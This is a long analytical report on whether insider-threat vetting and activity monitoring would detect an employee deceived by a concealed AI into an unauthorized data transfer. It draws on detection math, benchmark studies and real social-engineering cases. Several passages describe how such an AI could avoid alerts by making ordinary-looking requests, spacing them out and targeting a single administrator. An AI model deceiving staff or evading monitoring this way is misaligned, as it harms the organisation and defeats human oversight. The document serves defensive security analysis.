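Even in the best result in the table, the program would flag 200 employees, only 20 of whom had been deceived. In the first case, about 1.6% of flagged employees had been deceived, compared with 1.2% of the whole workforce. That difference is hardly enough to justify questioning anyone about a false request.

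The real effect may be even smaller, because programs detect problems that last for months, such as a divorce or a run of poor reviews, but a rushed afternoon doesn't show up in a personnel file. An employee with serious trouble at home may also check requests as carefully as ever.

Reducing stress looks more useful than detecting it. If stress raises the risk from 1% to 10%, 28 of the 1,000 employees are deceived each year. Relieving half of the 200 stressed employees would reduce that to 19, without anyone having to identify which of them would have obeyed a false request. If stress only doubles the risk, the same relief would reduce the number from 12 to 11. ODNI's emphasis on getting employees help could therefore protect some of them from deception, though officials presumably adopted it for other reasons.

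If stress contributed to a deceived employee's mistake, investigators examining the loss are more likely to find a divorce, a debt or a bad review in her file. These would fit the critical path well, so the investigators would be more likely to mistake her for a thief.

Treating her as a thief might also create the kind of insider the model describes. Shaw and Sellers discuss a chief information officer who lost his job for monitoring executives' communications and attacked the company's systems several years later. He said his motive was the rude and humiliating way security staff had handled him. An administrator who loses her job over an honest mistake, after an interview that assumes her guilt, would have a grievance she didn't have when she made the copy.

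## Activity monitoring and behavioral analytics

Even if nobody in the office notices anything odd about the administrator, her employer's computers record the copy as she makes it. Activity monitoring can therefore capture the harmful act itself, while vetting, polygraphs and colleagues' reports can at best reveal something connected with it. But the computers also record millions of harmless actions, and somebody has to find hers among them.

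### From log to alert

Monitoring begins with logs, the records that computers keep of events such as logons, file access, printing and exports of data. On classified networks, US agencies must also have the minimum capabilities listed by the National Insider Threat Task Force, which include recording keystrokes, capturing the screen, copying the full content of emails and chats, and keeping copies of files. Agencies can monitor unclassified networks in the same way, but the minimum standards don't require it.

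Nobody could compare 10,000 employees by reading their keystrokes, so the software reduces the logs to features. A feature is a number that summarizes part of a person's activity, such as how many files she copied today or how many emails she sent outside the organization. The choice of features limits what the system can detect. For example, if the administrator's dataset is a single large file, sending it would barely change her file count but would show up in the volume of data she sent.

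The software then needs a baseline for each feature. For a personal baseline, it uses the person's past activity to calculate a mean and a standard deviation, which measures how widely her days usually vary around that mean. The standard score, z, expresses how far today's value, x, is from normal:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose a user copies an average of 20 files a day, with a standard deviation of 5. His score is (24 − 20) / 5 = 0.8 on a day when he copies 24 files and (400 − 20) / 5 = 76 on a day when he copies 400. With an alert threshold of 3, the software raises an alert only about the day he copies 400.

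A peer baseline compares the user with people who do similar work, so it is useful for new employees, who have no history of their own. If the user's peers copy 300 files a day on average, with a standard deviation of 60, then copying 400 files gives a score of only (400 − 300) / 60 ≈ 1.7. The two baselines give different results here, so the designer has to decide which one to use.

A threshold of 3 sounds strict. If a person's daily counts followed a bell curve, she would exceed it by chance about once in 740 days. Among 10,000 employees, though, that is 13 or 14 false alerts a day from a single feature. If the software checked 35 independent features separately, the share of employees with at least one alert on a given day would be

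1 − (1 − 1/740)^35 ≈ 4.6%

or about 460 people. Real features overlap, which reduces the number, but real work is less regular than a bell curve, which increases it. Somebody who moves 50,000 files to a new server once a year will look alarming that day. One remedy is to combine the features into a single anomaly score and send analysts only the highest-scoring cases.

Analysts choose what should trigger an alert and then review the alerts. The task force describes monitoring as something analysts do, not just software an agency installs.

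### Sequences and rules

Sequence models take into account the order of events, which file counts ignore. Elbasheer and Akinfaderin (2025), in *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection*, describe each logon session with 35 features and arrange each employee's sessions in order. They train a transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern chatbots, to reproduce harmless activity. It makes larger errors on activity that doesn't fit the patterns it has learned, and a second algorithm then flags unusual errors.

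A sequence model might catch a thief using the administrator's password, because the thief may not know that she always opens the project folder and reads the transfer log before sending anything. But when the administrator herself acts on a false request, she probably reads the message, opens the dataset, makes the copy and replies, just as she would for a real one.

Rules work without a baseline. An agency can set an alert for every attempt to switch off the audit log, every use of administrator rights after hours, or every export to a server that isn't on an approved list. The third rule would flag the administrator's copy if the partner's server is new, however many files she normally sends. It would also flag the first genuine delivery to every new partner. A rule covers only what its author anticipated, so this one would miss the copy if the server was approved last year.

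The task force advises agencies to keep the details of their triggers secret even from the technology staff who install the software. These staff include many of the people with the most powerful accounts, whom the task force recommends monitoring more closely than others. A systems administrator therefore probably gets more scrutiny than most of her colleagues, which makes an alert more likely if the AI asks her for something strange.

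### Unusual requests and ordinary ones

The main advantage of these tools is that they need no evidence of motive. The same activity gets the same risk score whether the user is selling the files, handing them to a blackmailer or sending them to someone he takes for his manager. Deceived employees also have no reason to hide their copying among routine tasks, as a spy might. So if a concealed AI asks an employee for something far outside her normal work, monitoring has a good chance of flagging it.

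A harmful act inside the normal job has nothing to deviate from. The administrator sends datasets to partner organizations every month, and what makes this transfer harmful is that her manager didn't ask for it. No feature of the transfer records that fact. If false requests and genuine ones produce the same activity, then for any score and any threshold

P(alert | false request) = P(alert | genuine request)

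and the likelihood ratio between employees acting on false requests and those acting on genuine ones is 1. A more powerful model doesn't help, because it works from the same features. The software may still flag transfers to partners more often than it flags other office work, but then it is detecting transfers and not deceptions.

Most employers would presumably face a mixture of unusual and ordinary requests. Let u be the share of false requests that lead to unusual activity, d the detection rate for those, and f the false-alarm rate, which also applies to false requests that look ordinary. Then

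detection rate = u × d + (1 − u) × f

Suppose a monitoring system flags 80% of unusual requests and 1% of ordinary ones. If every false request is unusual, the system detects 80% of them. If one in ten is unusual, it detects 8.9%, and if none is, it detects 1%. In this example, detection depends more on which requests the deceiver chooses than on the quality of the software.

Slow manipulation is also hard to detect. In Dassanayake and colleagues' example of researchers who gradually widen an AI's access, using each new permission becomes part of the researchers' normal pattern. A baseline that updates itself will eventually include the wider access, as it should if the project is legitimate.

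### What 10,000 employees generate

If an employer has 10,000 staff, five of them deceived, a system with a 1% false-alarm rate will flag about 100 of the other 9,995. The table shows what the analysts receive at three detection rates, which are close to those the formula gave.

| Detection rate | Deceived employees flagged, on average | All alerts | Deceived employees as a share of alerts | Likelihood ratio |
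|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | about 104 | 3.8% | 80 |
| 10% | 0.5 | about 100 | 0.5% | 10 |
| 1% | 0.05 | about 100 | 0.05% | 1 |

The first row shows a good result. An analyst who spends an hour on each alert finds four deceived employees in under three weeks of work. In the second row, she has to review about 200 alerts for each deceived employee she finds, which an agency might still consider worthwhile if the data is valuable enough. In the third row, she would do just as well by picking 100 names from the staff list.

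These figures assume that the system judges each person once. If it judges everyone every working day and 1% of innocent days produce an alert, there are

10,000 × 250 × 0.01 = 25,000

false alerts a year. Suppose that each of the five deceived employees acts on one day and that the system detects four of them. Then only about one alert in 6,250 concerns a deception. At ten minutes per alert, two or three full-time analysts could handle the load, so cost isn't necessarily the obstacle. But each analyst would see one or two deceptions a year among roughly 10,000 innocent cases, and that experience would teach her to expect an innocent explanation. Anyone comparing published false-alarm rates should therefore check whether they refer to people, days or single events.

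### The imaginary company behind many of the tests

Employers rarely publish their staff's activity logs. The 2020 survey *Deep Learning for Insider Threat Detection* finds no comprehensive real-world dataset open to researchers. Many researchers instead test their methods on synthetic data from the CERT division at Carnegie Mellon University.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Glasser and Lindauer explain how they made the early versions of the dataset for a research program at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A computer program simulates a large organization over about 500 days. It gives each imaginary employee a job, friends, interests, a personality and a level of job satisfaction, and uses these to generate logons, emails, web visits and file copies. The designers then add a few threat scenarios developed with counterintelligence experts. In one scenario, layoffs reduce an employee's job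 satisfaction, and he becomes less punctual before he starts uploading documents.

Researchers mostly use three releases of the data. *Insight-LLM* (2025) gives the figures for the first two, and Elbasheer and Akinfaderin give the figures for the third.

| Release | Users | Insiders | Insiders as a share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| r4.2 | 1,000 | 70 | 7% |
| r5.2 | 2,000 | 99 | 5% |
| r6.2 | 4,000 | 5 | 0.1% |

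In r4.2, about one recorded activity in 4,500 belongs to an attack. The release's documentation, *Release 4, Dataset 2 Notes*, describes the amount of attack data as unrealistically high. According to the notes, every user also has a normal number of file copies per day, and a deviation from it can be considered significant. A method that scores deviations from a baseline should do well on this data because the designers built regular baselines into it.

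Release r6.2 contains one insider for each of five scenarios. *ADSAGE* (2020) describes the first four scenarios below, and *Capturing Structure Implicitly from Time-Series having Limited Data* (2018) describes the fifth.

- An employee who never used removable drives or worked late starts doing both, and uploads data to WikiLeaks.
- An employee looks for work at a competitor, then steals data on a thumb drive before leaving.
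- A disgruntled systems administrator uses a thumb drive to put a keylogger, a program that records typing, on his supervisor's computer.
- A member of a group hit by layoffs uploads documents to Dropbox for personal gain.
- An employee sends information from his work email to his home email.

CERT's scenarios include no deceived loyal user, because no one in them is acting on instructions they believe to be legitimate. The scenarios closely resemble the critical path from the previous section, with grievances, layoffs and new habits.

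Adding a deceived administrator would require different data as well as a sixth scenario. In r4.2, the file log records only copies to removable devices, so it would not include her transfer from one server to another. The program at first filled emails with words drawn at random from Wikipedia articles, and later with whole sentences, so the emails couldn't contain a persuasive request from a manager or a genuine one to compare it with.

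Glasser and Lindauer acknowledged these limits from the start. They say that synthetic data can confirm that a system detects a particular anomaly, such as very heavy use of USB drives, but cannot show that heavy users are more likely to be malicious. At best, they write, such data confirms that a system detects threats consistent with the designers' own models of normal and malicious behavior.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

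Elbasheer and Akinfaderin report some of the most impressive figures. They trained their sequence model on r4.2 and tested it on 384 users from all three releases, 174 of whom were malicious. The best version flagged 173 of the 174 malicious users and 12 of the 210 others. That is a detection rate of 99.4% and a false-alarm rate of 5.7%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 17.

Nearly half of those test users were malicious, so most of the flags were correct. A test with 120 harmless users and five malicious ones from r6.2 was closer to real conditions. The model found all five but also flagged seven harmless users, so most of its flags were false. Elbasheer and Akinfaderin left out most of the release's 3,995 harmless users. If the model flagged the same proportion of all of them, there would be about 233 false alarms, and only 2% of the people flagged would be malicious.

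Other studies also adjust the data in ways that make it hard to judge from their scores how well the models would work in an office. *MambaITD* (2025) artificially increases the number of rare malicious examples during training. This is a reasonable way to help a model learn, but every new example is a variation on the same scripted attacks. *Insider Threat Detection Using GCN and Bi-LSTM* (2025) uses only ten randomly selected users from r5.2. It also refers to 29 insiders in r6.2, whereas Elbasheer and Akinfaderin count five.

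In *Chimera*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025) tried to build a more realistic dataset than CERT. They used AI agents to play the 20 employees of a technology company, a finance firm and a medical institution for a simulated month each. Some agents carried out attacks alongside their normal duties. Five security experts rated the realism of sample logs from 1 to 5. CERT's logs averaged 1.78 and Chimera's 4.20, almost the same as the score for logs from a competition between real students.

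Yu and colleagues then tested four existing detection methods using the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct and has a maximum of 1. The methods scored between 0.91 and 0.96 on CERT data but only 0.69 to 0.82 on Chimera's. (The abstract gives averages of 0.99 and 0.83, which are higher than the detailed results support.)

Yu and colleagues got a more worrying result when they trained the methods on CERT data and tested them on Chimera's. Three of the four methods flagged every record, whether malicious or harmless, so their likelihood ratio was exactly 1. An agency that bought a system because of its CERT scores could see similar results, at least until the system had learned what was normal in its own offices.

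The newest of these studies, *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (Kausar, Muallem and colleagues, 2026), focuses on false alarms. It simulated an organization ten times, with eight malicious insiders in each run. A basic version of the system averaged 33.7 confirmed false positives per run. Requiring several kinds of evidence before confirming a case cut that average to 0.2 and raised the F1 score for identifying the insiders from 0.57 to 0.90. However, confirmation took longer, which matters because an administrator can copy a dataset in a few minutes.

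Requiring several kinds of evidence works for catching a thief, who may log in at night, search unfamiliar folders, compress the files and email them out. A deceived employee may produce only one unusual event, or none. If the only sign is her transfer to a new server, the basic system might flag it and the improved one might not. Kausar and colleagues didn't test this, since all their insiders were malicious. But a program that chose a system for its low number of false alarms could end up with one that is worse at finding people like the administrator.

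Flynt (2026), in *OrgForge-IT*, shows how monitoring can miss a careless employee. He generated 51 days of records for a simulated company and had ten AI models look for insider threats in them. The models reviewed a week at a time and escalated anyone who showed at least two suspicious signals. This worked for a disgruntled employee and a malicious one, but it could not catch Jordan, a developer who produced only one signal when he left a password or similar credential in his code.

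Flynt's solution was a separate scanner that reports exposed credentials immediately. It works because a password in shared code is a mistake whatever the reason. A similar scanner for the administrator's transfers would have to recognize a harmful transfer from that transfer alone, and hers looks like all the others.

### Tests that come close to a deceived employee

A few datasets include someone who means no harm. Two of the 15 attacks in Chimera are by "unintentional users", one a data leak and the other a theft of intellectual property. Yu and colleagues define such users to include those who are negligent or fall for phishing. But the detection scores combine all 15 attacks, so they don't show how well the methods did on these two. Yu and colleagues also write that agents with explicit adversarial intent schedule the malicious activity in advance, so it is doubtful that either simulated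 employee was deceived.

The LANDER project's *Insider Threat Data Corpus* (2016) contains twelve scenarios that could be insider threats, six of them true and six false positives. Including innocent activity that looks guilty makes the test fairer than using attacks alone. Neither label clearly fits the administrator, because she has innocent intentions but does the damage of a true threat.

Kausar and colleagues include a scenario in which someone uses a false work order or vendor message to obtain credentials or remote access, or to spread a harmful configuration file. The first two are ordinary phishing. An employee who installs the file because of an official-looking work order would be much closer to the administrator. However, the results again combine the scenarios and count malicious insiders.

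Other studies have involved real people. Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues, in *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*, added fictional malicious activity to the records of real computer users. For the *System for Prediction and Early Detection of Insider Attacks (SPEDIA) Dataset* (2025), technically trained participants carried out insider attacks amid simulated harmless work during a 30-day exercise. The attackers, real or fictional, also knew what they were doing.

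None of these studies tested in the field whether an employer's monitoring system could find staff acting on false instructions, and none of the benchmarks reports a detection rate for such staff. Agencies and software vendors may have run trials privately. Based on published results, the 80% and 10% in the workload table remain assumptions, and a system's score on CERT data doesn't show which is closer to the truth. The evidence on malicious insiders does suggest that software can find conspicuous changes in behavior, so it would probably detect a deceived employee who made such a change.

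### After the alert

Suppose the partner's server is new, the software flags the transfer, and an analyst opens the case ten minutes later. The analyst sees the administrator's name, the destination and the amount of data. As the previous section explained, the administrator's clean personnel file already gives the analyst a reason to close the case. The monitoring tool has also captured the message asking for the copy, and that message carries the name of the administrator's manager.

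The office's work-tracking system may even contain a ticket for the transfer. The administrator could have opened it herself, in good faith, and written that her manager had requested the transfer. The ticket would be authentic, so an analyst who checked it for forgery would find nothing wrong, even though the manager never made the request.

The message and the ticket make it look even more like authorized work, and this kind of evidence is good at ruling out theft. Suppose that a plausible ticket or message accompanies 90% of innocent transfers and 10% of thefts. Finding one then reduces the odds of theft to a ninth of what they were. If one also accompanies 95% of deceptions, the odds of deception change by a factor of

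95% / 90% ≈ 1.06

so they stay almost the same. These percentages are invented, but a deceived employee nearly always has some record of being asked, since a request is what deceived her. An analyst who treats the record as settling the matter has ruled out the wrong possibility.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often human analysts make this mistake. Flynt's experiment offers an indirect comparison by showing how AI models handle evidence about an innocent person. In his simulated company, an attacker named Jax calls an employee named Chris. Seventeen minutes later, someone logs in to Chris's account from an unfamiliar Mac on a home internet connection. All ten models connected the call with the login, but eight still classed Chris as suspicious or a likely threat.

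The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2, cleared Chris. He was working normally on his usual devices that day, so the Mac probably belonged to someone else. The administrator's case would have no such clue, because she made the copy herself, on her own computer. An AI analyst might therefore accuse her, as eight of the models accused Chris, or accept the ticket and close the case, and neither conclusion would lead to the concealed AI.

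Flynt's results come from a single simulated company. He published them in March 2026, so newer models may do better. The models also varied widely in how many innocent people they flagged. On records from before any of the attacks began, most of them wrongly escalated one of 48 employees, while Llama 3.3 escalated 39. An employer that let an AI model sort its alerts would need to know how often that model flags innocent people.

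Wrongly closing a case can also weaken the system later. The task force reports that advanced programs review their triggers statistically and remove inefficient ones, which is sensible given the number of false alarms. But the review depends on the analysts' decisions. If a trigger produces 104 alerts, four of them for deceived employees, and analysts close three of those four as authorized work, the program records one success instead of four. The trigger then appears a quarter as useful as it is, and the program may switch it off.

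## How deceptions of loyal staff came to light

Unlike simulated companies, real ones have had many deceived employees. In the best-known cases the deceivers were people, and most accounts include little about what the organizations' checks detected. Still, these cases are the closest thing to a field test of whether anything would expose the administrator's copy in time.

### Fifteen payments after a video call

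In January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer, asking for secret payments. According to Hong Kong police, the employee suspected a scam. The scammers then convinced the employee with a video call that used deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee made 15 payments totaling HK$200 million (about $25 million).

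About a week after the first message, the employee asked head office about the payments and discovered the fraud. Public accounts don't cover which approvals the payments needed or whether any software flagged them.

This case closely resembles the administrator's, because the employee had authority to make payments and carried out the harmful act for the deceivers. The employee suspected a deception before any money moved, but was reassured on a call that the deceivers had arranged. Head office confirmed the suspicion when asked, but this was a week too late to prevent the loss.

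### The phone calls to Twitter's staff

On the afternoon of July 14, 2020, callers claiming to be from the IT help desk phoned several Twitter employees and offered to fix a problem with the VPN, the encrypted connection that staff used to work from home. SC Media's *Twitter hackers lured employees to give up VPN credentials* reports that the story was credible because all the staff were using the VPN and routinely had trouble with it. The callers had also apparently researched employees' job titles.

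The callers sent Twitter employees to a copy of the VPN login page. According to CPO Magazine's *July Twitter Hack Began With Stolen VPN Credentials*, the callers entered each password on the real page as the employee typed it. The real page then sent the employee a request to approve the login, and some approved it.

The New York Department of Financial Services investigated the Twitter hack because the attackers had hijacked the accounts of cryptocurrency companies it regulates. SecurityWeek's *Twitter Hack* reports that the department found no evidence that any employee knowingly helped. *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release of New York State Department of Financial Services' Report* (Cooley, 2020) says that four employees gave up their login details. The first victim had no access to the tools for managing users' accounts. The attackers used that person's login to find out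 from internal pages who did, then phoned those people.

On July 15 they used the tools to target 130 accounts and tweeted from 45 of them, including Barack Obama's and Elon Musk's, promising to double any bitcoin people sent. Roughly a day after the first calls, they had collected about $118,000.

Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020) lists strict limits on access to the tools, regular audits of permissions and active monitoring for misuse, but the regulator found both the access controls and the security monitoring inadequate, according to Cooley. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's summary, *NYDFS Issues Report on Twitter Hack*, adds that Twitter had been without a chief information security officer for seven months.

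A magazine feature excerpted by the security site HITB says that Twitter's detection team had seen suspicious activity but made only a limited response, because such activity is constant on a network that large. BTW Media's *The console behind the public conversation* notes that the public record doesn't include the detection alerts, so outsiders can't tell what the team saw or whether it had anything to do with the deceived employees.

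The clearest warning came from other staff. CPO Magazine reports that Twitter first learned of the attack on July 15, when some of the employees the attackers had phoned reported the calls. According to BTW Media's timeline, responders were already investigating suspicious calls and logins at 3:18 p.m., when the attackers began taking over cryptocurrency companies' accounts. The attackers moved on to politicians and celebrities an hour later. Twitter started restricting verified accounts at 6:18 p.m., three hours after the takeovers began.

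The earlier calculation of an AI's chances assumed that one report ends the campaign. At Twitter, some employees reported the calls, and the campaign went on for hours. The security office can learn from a report of a strange call that somebody is trying to deceive staff, but not which employee believed the same caller.

The attackers requested archives of personal data for 59 Twitter accounts but obtained only seven. CPO Magazine attributes the failure of the other 52 requests to Twitter's policy of following up manually to verify them. The policy applied whether or not anyone suspected the person asking.

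### Password resets at Clorox

Clorox, which makes cleaning products, hired Cognizant to run the help desk that reset Clorox employees' passwords. In July 2025 Clorox sued Cognizant for $380 million over a cyberattack that began with calls to the help desk on August 11, 2023. The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* describes the allegations call by call.

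A caller posing as a Clorox employee allegedly asked for a new password and got one without proving their identity. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) quotes the help-desk agent from a transcript in the suit: "So let me provide the password to you OK?" According to Clorox, the help desk changed the impersonated employee's login details six times in one day. It replaced passwords, reset the second login check twice, and registered a new phone number for security codes. The caller then allegedly used the same method to take over an IT security employee's account.

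Resetting passwords was an ordinary part of the agents' job, so the requests would have looked normal. None of the press accounts suggests that the agents knew who was calling. Clorox said in its complaint, quoted in Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025), that Cognizant "was not duped by any elaborate ploy".

Clorox's rules included two checks that could have exposed the deception. Agents had to verify callers with the identity tool MyID or, if it was unavailable, ask for facts such as the name of the caller's manager. They also had to email the employee and the employee's manager about each password reset. The emails seem the stronger check, because an attacker can look up a manager's name but the real employee would know if they hadn't asked for a reset. Clorox alleges that the agents neither verified the caller nor sent the emails.

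Cognizant rejects the blame, saying that Clorox hired it for a narrow range of help-desk services, which it reasonably performed, and that Clorox's own cybersecurity was inept. Atkins reports in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (2026) that a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation in March 2026 but let most of the suit continue. That ruling doesn't establish that the allegations are true.

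Accounts differ on how quickly Clorox noticed the intruder. The Record reports Clorox's claim that it took three hours. CPO Magazine counts those three hours from when the attackers deployed ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The Record, however, says Clorox never confirmed that ransomware was used. Infosecurity Magazine's *Clorox Sues IT Service Provider Cognizant for Causing 2023 Cyber-Attack* dates the detection to August 14, three days after the calls. All three could be right if the attackers spent the weekend inside the network before doing anything conspicuous.

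The press accounts don't say what alerted Clorox, or whether anyone monitored the help desk. Software that compared each agent's activity with their past activity would probably have found nothing unusual in a few more resets. Six changes to a single account in one day might have stood out if software had counted resets by account instead of by agent.

### An analyst who did not exist

In the "Robin Sage" experiment, the security specialist Thomas Ryan opened social network accounts for a fictional young woman who worked as a security analyst. He wanted to study how people's trust depended on her gender, occupation, education and connections, according to the InfoconDB abstract of his talk *Getting In Bed With Robin Sage* (2010). For about a month he used the accounts to befriend people in the military, intelligence and security.

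Dark Reading's *'Robin Sage' Profile Duped Military Intelligence, IT Security Pros* reports that an Army Ranger who accepted Robin as a friend inadvertently revealed his position in Afghanistan through location data in his photographs. Nobody had given the Ranger an order, so the experiment tested trust more than obedience. Robin's profession and contacts made her seem legitimate, much as the manager's name does for the message to the administrator. Each person who accepted her also made her look more credible to the next.

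Many of her contacts had presumably passed background investigations, but they still trusted her. The published reports don't mention whether any employer's monitoring detected their communication with her. If staff were using personal accounts at home, their employers may have had little to monitor.

Some people realized she was fake. Dark Reading mentions a man named Nickerson who caught on quickly. We Are The Mighty, a website about military life, reports that several security professionals tried to verify her identity and that some confirmed the deception, but nobody raised an effective alarm. They had no obvious shared office to report it to, and anyone who quietly declined her request protected only himself. Ryan kept collecting contacts until he chose to stop.

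### An alert that came in time

At the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, monitoring helped stop a deception early. On Sunday, February 5, 2023, several employees received text messages telling them to log in urgently through a link. Most ignored the messages, but one entered a username and password. In *Social Engineering*, Lunglhofer gives the company's account of what followed.

The attacker tried to log in with the stolen password but couldn't pass the second login check. About 20 minutes later, the attacker phoned the employee, claimed to be from Coinbase's IT department and asked for help. The employee logged in to a workstation and began following the caller's instructions. As the requests became odder, the employee grew suspicious but kept talking.

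Coinbase's monitoring system had meanwhile alerted the company's incident responders to unusual activity on the employee's account. One of them messaged the employee on the company's internal system and asked about it. The employee realized something was seriously wrong and broke off contact with the attacker. The responders then suspended the employee's access and investigated.

The attacker obtained employees' names, email addresses and some phone numbers, but no money or customer information. Coinspeaker's *Coinbase Confirms Cybersecurity Attack Targeted at Employees* quotes a spokesperson saying the attacker also saw some material through a shared screen. Monitoring therefore limited the harm but didn't prevent all of it.

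Lunglhofer writes that the responders were dealing with the problem within 10 minutes of the start of the attack, but does not say which event he counts as the start. Lunglhofer probably means the phone call, because the responder's message interrupted the conversation with the attacker. If he means the text messages, the alert came before the call and the responder took longer to act on it.

The responder's handling of the alert mattered at least as much as the alert itself. The responder could have closed the case on seeing a loyal employee using the right account, but instead asked the employee a question through a channel the attacker didn't control. However, the employee already had doubts, and might have defended the caller if the requests had seemed normal.

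It is also unclear how well the alert itself would work in the administrator's case. Lunglhofer doesn't say exactly what triggered it. He advises other companies to look for logins through outside VPN services, downloads of remote-control software and attempts to search staff directories, all of which suggest an outsider trying to get in. A concealed AI could ask the administrator for a routine copy without causing any of these.

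### What raised the alarm

The table compares the five cases. Times run from the deceiver's first known contact with staff, except at Coinbase, where the starting point is uncertain.

| Case | What loyal staff did | First known alarm | Time to the alarm | Harm by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arup | Made 15 payments | The employee asked head office | About a week | $25 million sent |
| Twitter | Gave callers their login details | Other employees reported the calls; monitoring may also have registered something | About a day or less | Attackers inside the network, most famous accounts not yet hijacked |
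| Clorox (alleged) | Reset a caller's passwords | Clorox detected the intruder, by unknown means | Between three hours and three days | Attackers had privileged access |
| Robin Sage | Befriended an invented person | Individuals checked who she was | Quickly for some, but no general alarm | A soldier's position exposed, timing unclear |
| Coinbase | Gave away a password and followed a caller's instructions | Monitoring alert | About 10 minutes | At most, some staff contact details |

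None of the accounts attributes a discovery to vetting, or describes a record check or personnel file that pointed to one of these employees before the harm. This is weak evidence against vetting, because few of the accounts mention it at all, and a background check that kept out a gullible applicant would leave no incident to report.

Monitoring fairly clearly worked at Coinbase. It may have detected the attack on Twitter, but to no effect, and perhaps detected the one on Clorox late. In these three cases an outsider was using, or trying to use, somebody else's account, which is unusual activity that software can detect. At Arup and in the Robin Sage experiment, loyal people handed over the money or information themselves, and no report of either case mentions an alert. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, but the administrator's case belongs with Arup and Robin Sage.

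Employees at both Arup and Coinbase had doubts early on, but the results were very different. The Arup employee took those doubts to a video call full of impostors, while the Coinbase employee heard from a real colleague. Doubt therefore seems to help mainly when it leads to a conversation with someone the deceiver isn't impersonating.

At Twitter, the useful reports came from colleagues who had also received calls. Colleagues can raise this kind of alarm only if the deceiver approaches several people. If a concealed AI writes only to the administrator, nobody else has a strange message to report.

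Outside parties mostly limited the damage. After the scam tweets appeared, four cryptocurrency companies blocked attempted transfers worth about $1.35 million, more than ten times what the thieves collected, BTW Media reports. Strangers were not the first to raise any of the five alarms, though in the AI Security Institute's case a student who was a stranger gave the first warning about the malicious code.

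Visible damage eventually exposes some deceptions, depending on what the deceiver takes. A missing $25 million shows up in the accounts, and millions of people can see a false tweet. When the administrator copies her dataset, the original stays in place and her project carries on as before. The Robin Sage disclosures were similarly hard to notice, and most people learned of them only from Ryan.

### Cases that never become public

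Much of what is known about these cases comes from people who had a reason to disclose them or the power to do so. Police described the Arup fraud, a regulator investigated Twitter, Clorox went to court, and Ryan gave a conference talk. Coinbase chose to describe its near miss. Lunglhofer admits that such incidents embarrass the employee and frustrate everyone else, but argues that companies should be more open about them.

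Companies and agencies could often stop deceptions early, yet these successes would almost never become public. A company that stops a deception in ten minutes usually has no legal claim to bring and no angry customers to answer. It may also prefer not to tell attackers how its alerts work. Agencies that do classified work have even stronger reasons to stay silent.

They could also be rare. The public cases are weak evidence either way, as a few invented figures show. Suppose that 100 deceptions occur in each of two worlds, one where monitoring usually works and one where it seldom does.

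| | Monitoring often works | Monitoring seldom works |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptions stopped early | 50 | 5 |
| Share of those made public | 2% | 20% |
| Deceptions that cause visible damage | 30 | 30 |
| Share of those made public | 60% | 60% |
| Deceptions nobody discovers | 20 | 65 |
| Public successes and failures | 1 and 18 | 1 and 18 |

The public sees one success and 18 failures in both worlds, although monitoring stops ten times as many deceptions in the first. More press reports wouldn't distinguish between the two. An employer would need to know how many alerts led to an early stop and how many deceptions nobody noticed, which is much harder to find out. Staged deceptions, like simulated phishing, could help estimate how many go unnoticed.

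Coinbase's account, if accurate, shows that monitoring can help a deceived employee in time. Twitter's shows that prompt reports from colleagues don't always end an attack. Neither account shows how often these outcomes occur.

### Human deceivers and a concealed AI

The deceivers in these cases also made mistakes or took risks that an AI might avoid. The Twitter attackers had to phone employees before they knew who could use the account tools, and each call to the wrong person gave that person a chance to report them. An AI assistant that already reads the office's mail could contact the right person first.

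The Twitter hackers were also in a hurry and wanted attention. Just before 2 p.m. on July 15, they posted pictures of Twitter's internal tool from hijacked accounts, BTW Media reports, and soon afterward they were asking the public for money. An AI trying to obtain a dataset would not need attention, and it could space out its requests. The caller in Clorox's complaint allegedly got six changes to one account in a day, which somebody could have noticed, but one change a month would look like requests from a forgetful employee.

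An AI can approach far more people than these callers did, which raises both its chance of success and the risk that someone will report it. Some of those people may also tell each other about the contact, which Robin Sage's skeptics mostly failed to do. An AI that approaches only one well-chosen administrator has fewer chances to succeed, but she is the only witness.

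## Proposals to make the checks look for deception

Vetting files and lists of warning signs describe the administrator, but the deception starts with a message from someone else. A security office could look for signs that someone is targeting her, check where her instructions come from, or apply personnel checks to the AI systems that might be sending them. All three could work even if the employee is entirely loyal.

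### Signs that someone is targeting an employee

An insider-threat program could add signs of deception to its list of indicators. These could include an unfamiliar requester, pressure for secrecy or speed, an instruction that bypasses the usual channel, or similar requests to several employees. Analysts could find these signs in staff reports or in the emails and chats that monitoring software already captures.

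*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on which signs people notice. The researchers asked 180 US workers about their jobs and had OpenAI's GPT-4o, by now an old model, write eight phishing emails for each worker. The least personalized emails mentioned only the worker's employer. The most personalized also used the worker's name, job title and duties, a colleague's name, and a project they shared. Participants knew all the emails were fake. They rated how convincing each one was, said what they would do with it, and explained their highest and lowest ratings.

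The table counts the comments on four features of the emails.

| Feature | Comments that it raised suspicion | Comments that it made the email convincing |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | 58 | 4 |
| Action requested | 123 | 38 |
| Sender | 84 | 61 |
| Urgency | 39 | 43 |

In the study by Francia and colleagues, the clearest warning sign was a message that came through the wrong channel. One participant, for example, would normally have looked for a document in Microsoft Teams instead of clicking a link in an email. Urgency was almost useless by itself, because some people took a deadline as a sign of a trick and others took it as a sign of a real work task. The study had no separate category for secrecy.

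Since every email was fake, the study can't show how often genuine messages have the same features. That depends partly on the office. Suppose 90% of false requests arrive outside the ticket system where staff are supposed to log transfers. If 30% of genuine requests also skip it, the likelihood ratio is 3. If only 1% do, it is 90. An employer can make a skipped ticket much more informative by getting managers to use the system.

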